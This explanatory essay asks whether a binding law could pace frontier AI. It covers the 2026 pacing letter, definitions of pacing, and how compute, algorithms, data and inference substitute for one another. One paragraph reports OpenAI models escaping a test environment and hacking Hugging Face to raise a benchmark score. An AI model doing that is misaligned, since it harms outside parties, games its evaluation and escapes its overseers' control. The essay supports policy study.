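# Can a binding rule pace frontier AI when progress has many inputs?

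## What does it mean to pace frontier AI, and what must a binding rule act on?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Pacing it means deliberately controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. People have argued about slowing AI down since at least 2023, when the usual word was "pause". "Pacing" caught on after 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

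The letter's signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet, so the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build them. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

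Who signed the letter matters more than how many people did. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 by 2 August. That is few relative to the size of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduced a tally of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though these figures are rough because the headcounts come from LinkedIn. xAI, the AI company inside Elon Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

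Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic tied its support to its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. OpenAI was less committal, writing that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. The alarm was therefore probably real, but a company gives up nothing immediately by signing a request to prepare tools.

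In September the companies went further. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI wanted those rules to be based on what models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, did not think Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was by then winning the race it proposed to slow, and Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all. That worry is a good reason to look for a binding rule, meaning a requirement backed by law or a treaty, with penalties for breaking it.

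### Two definitions of pacing

A binding rule needs more precision than the letter offers. The signatories don't specify what to slow, by how much, on what evidence or on whose decision. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained in a clause-by-clause critique that "emerging risks" could mean today's security lapses or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the critique, thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when it will arrive. Their views did differ. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Almost four months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the trouble with pacing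 was that "no one knows what that means".

That is a little harsh, since two groups had offered definitions by then. The broader one comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the days after the letter, defines pacing as "moderating the time" at which companies develop AIs more capable than some chosen level, either in one country or internationally.

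Under this definition, a rule's effect is how long it delays the development of a given AI capability. Suppose companies would build an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work in June 2027 without a rule and in June 2028 with one. The rule has delayed that AI by twelve months, whatever happened to chip sales or product launches. Because the measure uses the date of development rather than release, a model that exists only inside a company counts. The group judges its own ideas this way. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their proposed cap on the computing power companies devote to improving capabilities would delay an AI-driven explosion of progress by about a year.

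The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called the term vague and proposed something narrower. Policymakers would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set danger thresholds for them. The government would act only after a company crossed a threshold, giving it incentives to move chips and people out of the risky research and into serving customers, building applications, making models safer or making society more resilient. IFP expects that even with this policy, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

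The two definitions differ on how much certainty they require before acting. IFP finds the evidence on acceleration mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Given this mixed evidence, a conditional rule is attractive because it would do little harm if the fears prove wrong, and because a sceptic who doubts that AI will ever cross the threshold can accept it alongside someone who expects the crossing next year. But it works only if somebody notices the crossing in time, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to pace development today, with almost no preparation.

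The broader definition is more useful for comparing rules because it lets us measure how many months a rule delays a capability. The same measure applies to an IFP-style policy once a company has crossed the line.

### Pace and pause, threshold and cap

A pause is a pace of zero. The AI Futures Project describes a single rule that could either slow or pause development, depending on the percentage it sets. If the law made companies use at least 70% of their compute (the computing work that AI chips do) to run models for outside customers, development would slow. At 100% it would mostly stop, though engineers would still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data and save it for later.

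In politics, pacing and pausing are much further apart. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project replied a day later. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard for an international deal.

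Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it takes many years, longer than the US lead over China, and that slowing down only in the US therefore can't be enough. Nobody has a good way to settle this yet, but whoever is right, a law to pause AI would have to specify what companies must stop doing or do less of.

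Thresholds and caps are also easy to confuse. A threshold is a level above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, and by itself it forbids nothing. A cap is a level that no one may exceed. SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, contains both. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe it, the bill covers a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Those are thresholds. A company may pass them as freely as it likes, and all that happens is that the rest of the bill applies to it. The cap comes afterwards: only a set percentage of the company's compute could go to frontier research and development. (A separate provision would make companies wait before using a new model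 in that research.)

### What the law limits in December 2026

No law in force appears to limit how fast a company may develop frontier AI. SB 27 is only a bill, and its limits would not start until April 2027. Amodei's second essay, from the end of November, outlines principles for legislation that Congress has yet to write.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) found only a vague reference to future laws in it. Anthropic has since promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario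 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how little that is. Whatever its length, the commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic could drop it.

Some American states have frontier AI safety laws. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three of them wrote to the companies and asked them to work together on pacing. In the letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they describe coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. Their request suggests that these three laws do not already limit the pace of development.

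Export controls have come closest to a legal limit on the pace of frontier AI. Over the summer they forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. As Nolan describes them, these measures restricted access to finished models. They could cost a company a lot of money without delaying its next model, because it may still be able to use a model in its own research even if it can't sell it.

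### The five inputs

To see what a law could limit instead, imagine a company building a model called Heron. The company runs many thousands of AI chips for months, and the arithmetic they do is Heron's training compute. The company's researchers choose the algorithms, meaning the model's design and training method, and better algorithms achieve the same ability with less arithmetic. Heron learns from data such as text, code and images, some of it produced by older models. After this first large run, engineers train Heron further, for instance by rewarding correct answers, until it is good at real work. This stage is called post-training. Running the model when people use it is called inference, and Heron will often do better on a hard task if it can use more compute.

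Some employees of the company that made Heron use it to write code, run experiments and produce data for its successor, so the last input on the list contributes to all the others. This makes it hard to say what counts as "development". In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company ordered to spend most of its compute on outside customers could have one of them use the model to generate training data, and then take the data back. The group would therefore add two rules to protect the original one, forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

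### Five tests for the object of a rule

The object of a rule is the quantity, activity or body that the rule limits. It might be the size of a training run, the share of compute that goes to research, a score on a set of evaluations, or the company itself. The tests below for comparing these objects are this reference's own and do not come from any law or published proposal.

1. Outsiders can observe it.
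2. It tracks capability, so that a tighter limit means a later date for the capabilities in question.
3. It is hard to substitute around: companies can't easily make up for it with more of some other input.
4. It keeps its meaning as methods change.
5. Lawmakers can write it into law, and a regulator can adjust it.

What auditors can observe depends partly on their access. Auditors with the same access as employees could check how much compute goes to customers. They would have much more trouble deciding whether an experiment is safety or capabilities research, since the company knows more than they do and most research is probably a mixture. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish whatever they do with the compute they set aside for safety. Auditors would then only have to check that the work is public, and a company that passed off capabilities research as safety research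 would be giving the results to its rivals.

Tracking capability and resisting substitution are different tests, and an object can pass one but fail the other. Evidence from before a rule can't settle how companies will behave under it. The size of the first training run might predict a model's ability very well for years, until a law caps it. Heron's makers then have a reason to put their effort into post-training or better algorithms, and the size of the first run becomes a much weaker guide to ability.

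The fourth test is about time, because a fixed cap on compute can loosen over the years. If algorithms improve, 10^25 operations will produce a better model in 2028 than in 2026, so a cap at that number will restrict capability less each year even if every company complies. Someone has to keep adjusting the number, which is why the fifth test covers adjusting a rule as well as drafting it. Giving officials discretion also carries risks. The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government cap each company's assessed risk of catastrophe, but it warns that such assessments are subjective and that a malicious government could use them against a company it dislikes. The group thinks a limit on compute would apply equally to all frontier companies.

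An object that does well on one of these tests will often do badly on another. People care about risk, but nobody can measure it directly. Compute is easy to count but is only a distant proxy for risk. Probably no object passes all five tests. A rule can still be useful if its object fails a test, especially the substitution test. A limit that companies need eight months to get around still paces progress, because the capability arrives later than it would have.

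## How do compute, algorithms, data and other inputs combine to produce progress?

How quickly a company can get around a limit on one input depends on how well its other inputs can substitute for it. Researchers usually start with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficient the methods are relative to a base year. If the makers of Heron find a way to train an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, the same chips give them twice as much effective compute.

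*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that training compute in leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Suppose Heron took 10^26 operations to train. A year later, its makers can use 4.5 × 10^26 operations, and their methods need only a third as many operations for the same performance. Their new model should be about as good as one trained with 1.35 × 10^27 operations using the old methods, so effective compute has grown 13.5 times. Anthropic has informally estimated that better post-training adds another factor of three a year, which would bring the total to about 40.

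All estimates of these factors are rough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says training compute grows four times a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says five. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its post-training figure.

Data don't get a factor of their own, although the safety report lists them as a third input and finds that training datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on D fragments of text, needs roughly 6 × N × D operations. A bigger dataset therefore already counts as more compute. Better data count as better methods, since the model then needs less training to reach the same ability. The standard formula for how model size and data combine, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is:

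loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and E is the part that no model can remove. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from past training runs. Adding more text shrinks the last term towards zero, but A/N^α stays the same until the model gets bigger, so even in this simple formula one input can only partly make up for another.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

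The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted the formula to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper modified the formula so that N and D could count for more each year, as if the model and its dataset had grown. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023 that adds up to a 22,000-fold saving. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for more than half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

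Later estimates are much higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found a rate of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the averaging method. Ho's best guess, in an Epoch AI essay, is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the range in the literature as 3 to 60.

A range this wide makes it hard to set a cap. Suppose a law cut a company's training compute to a tenth, but methods kept improving at the old rate. The company would make up the loss in about 25 months if efficiency grew threefold a year, and in less than seven months if it grew 60-fold.

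Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Ho and Besiroglu's team looked only at pre-training, the first large training run, and their data stop in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Ho's essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Scher uses data from 2023 to 2025 and scores models on an index of ten benchmarks, so the results include gains from post-training. But they mostly leave out the compute used for post-training and the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. So some of the apparent saving is compute that companies moved to another stage.

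The other big difference is whose progress a study measures. Scher separates catching up from advancing the frontier. Catching up means matching an existing model's ability with less compute than that model took. It's fairly easy to measure, because researchers can pick a level of ability, find the model that had reached it with the least compute by each date, and plot the trend. Progress at the frontier is how much the best models improve, at a given amount of compute, because of better methods. This is harder to measure, because nobody trains a model with old methods on a new compute budget just for comparison.

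Unlike leaders, followers know that the thing can be done, and they can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example in Ho's essay, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it can't by itself produce a model better than any that exists. Consistent with this, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, with a factor of only 7.5 from algorithmic improvements that developers shared.

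If a legal cap pushed companies back below a scale they had already reached, they would regain the abilities of their existing models at the catch-up rate, because they could still use those models to help train new ones. They would then advance beyond those abilities at the slower frontier rate.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Scher's estimates for individual levels of ability ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In one case, Grok 3 was the first model to reach a level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. The difference arose because xAI trained Grok 3 inefficiently or because the compute estimates were off, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. A critic in the comments thought such outliers accounted for the whole result, but withdrew the claim when Scher reran the analysis without two of them and still got a median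 of 16. Scher also forecast that matching one particular DeepSeek model would take 20 times less compute a year later. The critic replied with a forecast of about 13 times less, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested.

For the lower estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this clearly false, and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower. It would be reasonable to plan for several-fold growth a year at the frontier and perhaps 20-fold for followers, though the true figures could be well outside these.

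(Three times a year also turns up for inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen at close to the rate for pre-training. The match is easy to over-read, since a company can make a finished model cheaper to run without learning how to train a better one.)

### Gains that grow with scale

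GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. But Ho points out that the two designs don't look very different, so it is unclear where the gains came from.

To find the sources of algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade and measured how much extra compute each omission required. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even after adding estimates from other studies for innovations they couldn't test, the team could explain a gain of less than 100 times at this small scale, compared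 with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

They then trained models of different sizes to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 training runs, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and this gain is also greater in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the reconstruction's total gain of 3,360 times.

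If this is right, much of what looked like steady discovery was a couple of discoveries becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. The rate of progress then depends on the baseline. In the same paper, a series of modern Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against a slightly simpler Transformer.

This is why algorithms and compute are partly complements: each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose a cap leaves the makers of Heron's successor with a tenth of the compute they had planned to use. To make up for it, they need methods that are ten times as efficient at the smaller scale. A new design that would have saved them a factor of ten at full scale may save only a factor of four at a tenth of it, and then it doesn't close the gap. They may not even notice the design, because its advantage over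 a well-tuned older one is small in the runs they can afford. (Finding new methods doesn't always take much compute, though: Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that about half of 36 innovations would have fitted under very tight caps.)

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the historical path of growing compute with a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10^18 operations, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and Fogelson's paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute. Making up for a tenfold cut in compute would take about two years at the faster rate and about three and a half at the slower one. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, and a similar discovery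 might not happen again. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that the case for also banning algorithmic research is weaker.

That conclusion is plausible for pre-training but goes beyond the evidence for everything else. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Ho describes the extension to frontier scale as heroic. Small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve also change the totals a lot. Some likely corrections would strengthen the finding. For example, Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, as worth a constant factor of two. Forethought cites studies in which the advantage is larger and grows with scale.

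The bigger gap is that the experiments left out post-training and data. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better on larger models but admits that nobody has shown this cleanly. Ho observes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. If this spending can produce a better model without a larger training run, a cap on training compute won't be enough to pace progress, despite the complementarity between algorithms and compute.

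### A number for substitution

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one for two inputs is:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the input that a law caps, L is the input that companies can still increase, and a is the weight on K. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). The inputs are substitutes when this elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one.

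If a = 0.5 and K, L and Y all start at 1, how much L would restore output to 1 after K falls to 0.1?

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the formula becomes Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². The capped input contributes 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16, so keeping Y at 1 requires 0.5√L to equal the remaining 0.84, which makes L about 2.8. At an elasticity of 1, r approaches zero and the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), so offsetting a tenfold cut in K takes a tenfold increase in L. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = 0.5/K + 0.5/L. With K at a tenth, the first term alone is 5, so Y stays below a fifth however large L gets.

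| Elasticity | Output if L doesn't change | L needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 18% | No amount is enough; output stays below 20% |

The last row is like a project in which running experiments takes five months and thinking about the results takes another five. With a tenth of the compute, the experiments take 50 months. Even if unlimited brilliant researchers cut the thinking time to zero, the project still takes 50 months instead of ten.

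The size of the cut also matters. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that loses 40% of K can recover by tripling L, but no increase in L can make up for a loss of half or more. At 0.8 the inputs are still complements, but about 400 times as much L would make up for cutting K to a tenth. Whether a cap on one of two complementary inputs holds capability down therefore depends on how far the elasticity is below one, how tight the cap is and how fast the other input can grow.

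Anyone who uses effective compute assumes, probably without meaning to, that the elasticity of substitution between compute and efficiency is exactly one. Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency always cancels a tenfold loss of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regard this assumption as wrong in light of the evidence on scale. They illustrate the opposite extreme with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. If compute then falls to 10, capability falls to 100, and no gain in efficiency can raise it again. The truth probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two formulas.

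There is also more than one elasticity to know, because inputs combine at two points in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Researchers, AI systems and compute for experiments produce better algorithms, and those algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce a more capable model. Researchers might be a poor substitute for experiments even if better data are a good substitute for a longer training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how well researchers and experimental compute replace each other, and it was inconclusive.

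The more capable model can then help improve the next round of algorithms, so progress itself increases one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would make progress accelerate even if training compute and the number of researchers stayed constant. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by about 15%. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point from productivity gains that Anthropic's engineers reported, and they think even that is too high.

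But their calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If the rate is tenfold, as Ho guesses, and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Ho still leans against a runaway, because part of the measured progress came from growing training compute and would stop if that growth stopped. Since the loop is this close to the threshold on some assumptions, a freeze on training compute might not stop progress.

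Elasticities can change over time, even though economists call the formula "constant elasticity". OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate from 2024 would describe companies that hardly used this input. A cap would also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If they expected compute to stay scarce, they might learn to get much more out of small runs, as academic groups already try to do. A cap could then constrain progress tightly in its first year, while companies have only methods built for huge runs, and less as they find others.

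## How far can one input make up for another?

Nobody has measured an elasticity of substitution for a whole AI company, but researchers have measured how much of one input can replace another for some pairs of inputs. Suppose a rule leaves the makers of Heron's successor with a tenth of the training compute they wanted. They could let the smaller model work longer on each task, put more effort into post-training, build better software around it, or train it on the outputs of a stronger model. Each of these helps up to a point, and the measurements give some idea of the limits.

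### More inference in place of more training

A trained model can use extra compute to write out intermediate steps before it answers, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or search through possible moves as a chess program does. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared techniques like these in July 2023, before reasoning models existed, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They fitted curves to published results on language, code and images, and ran their own agents of different sizes on the board game Hex. They found that the amount of training compute this extra compute could replace depended heavily on the kind of task.

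| Kind of task | Increase in compute per use | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the rates in the last row only for coding problems and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can test a huge number of attempts automatically. In 2023 they didn't expect many economically important tasks to allow this kind of testing. That expectation looks less reliable now that AI companies use their models heavily to write code for their own research.

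The total compute this takes depends on how often people use the model. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to produce one token (a fragment of text) is about the square root of the number used in training, so a model trained with 10^26 operations needs about 10^13 per token. Training a smaller model with 10^25 operations saves 9 × 10^25. If the smaller model needs 30 times as much compute per answer as the larger one, it uses up that saving by the time it has given answers that would have taken the larger model roughly 300 billion tokens. A company with millions of customers would reach that point quickly, but a research team with a few hundred hard problems might never reach it. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected that companies might keep the strengthened versions for a few users, and perhaps use them to speed up their own AI research.

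Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and made the trade-off much more important. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by estimated training compute and compared each group's best scores at different amounts of output. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The study's summary gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

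A smaller model does less arithmetic for each token. By the square-root rule, a token from the smaller models takes about a third as much compute, so 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much. Substitution may therefore be easier than the token counts suggest. But the groups contain different models from different dates, nobody trained the same model twice for this comparison, and outsiders had to estimate the training compute of most closed models. The true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

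A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, and in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis it scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use while dealing with a customer. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests. These results come from one pair of models at two effort settings, but if the pattern holds generally, extra inference replaces training least well on the tasks that matter most for a pacing rule.

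### Post-training and the software around a model

Companies can also improve a model after its first large training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. They reviewed published work on tool use, prompting and several other techniques, and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Each figure applies to the tasks that the technique suits. For example, teaching a model to use a web browser helps a lot when the answer is on the web.

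Two years later, something similar happened at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for teaching models to reason then let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could perform as well as one given $200 million and $2 million without them.

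These figures are rough, since OpenAI published neither model's training compute and the saving varies between tests. They also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. To some extent, then, OpenAI replaced compute in the final run with compute in earlier experiments.

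It would be hard to make the same saving again. Scaling up post-training was cheap because companies had spent so little on it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase that spending tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pre-training used to. Epoch AI also thought OpenAI had already scaled post-training as far as it could in the time available, because going further would have taken more experiments and more high-quality data. Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

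That forecast seems to have been right. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site. Anthropic's Mythos models may be another example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 operations, roughly in line with the long-run growth in training compute. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, at one time the largest run Epoch knew of. So a cap at GPT-4.5's level in early 2025 wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-5, but it would have ruled out GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI built it.

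Companies can improve a system without any training by changing its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. Some of the largest recent effects are on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a model on small interactive games without telling it the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

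GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in September. It scored 62.7% for $26,000 in the test's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. In a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the runs also used different levels of reasoning effort. But the lower score came from the run at maximum effort, so effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

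The standard harness made Astra lose much of what it had worked out, and a person who kept losing their notes would also do badly at these games, so the gain should not be read as 37 points of new ability. A company can fix that problem only once, and a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement on this test. The results also don't show whether the better harness would have helped a model from 2024 much.

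Software built for a single test can also score well on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in this year's competition with a system that anyone can run offline. That is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, though the conditions weren't the same. But such a system would be no use for writing a legal contract, and a rule on frontier AI is about general-purpose models.

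### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a student model trains on a stronger teacher's answers, lets a developer skip much of the original training. The teacher's developer has already used the compute needed to find out which lines of reasoning work, so the student only has to imitate them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two ways of training a model with 32 billion parameters to reason. One copy learned by trial and error through large-scale reinforcement learning. Another learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The copy that learned by trial and error solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the copy that imitated R1 solved 72.6%.

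Companies with little compute have a strong reason to work this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Efficient methods explain part of this, and distillation's share is disputed.

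A model can also teach a successor of the same size if it has a lot of time to think. Imagine that a model called Heron solves 40% of a set of problems when it answers at once and 80% after an hour on each. Its developers could collect the hour-long solutions, throw out the wrong ones and train a new model to produce the rest immediately. Given an hour, the new model might solve problems that Heron couldn't, and the developers could use those solutions to train the next model.

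AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved in roughly this way. Searching through possible moves made it play better than its neural network could alone, and the network then learned from the results of the search. But Go, unlike most work, has rules that determine who won. If Heron's makers can't tell which of its solutions are wrong, the next model will learn the mistakes too.

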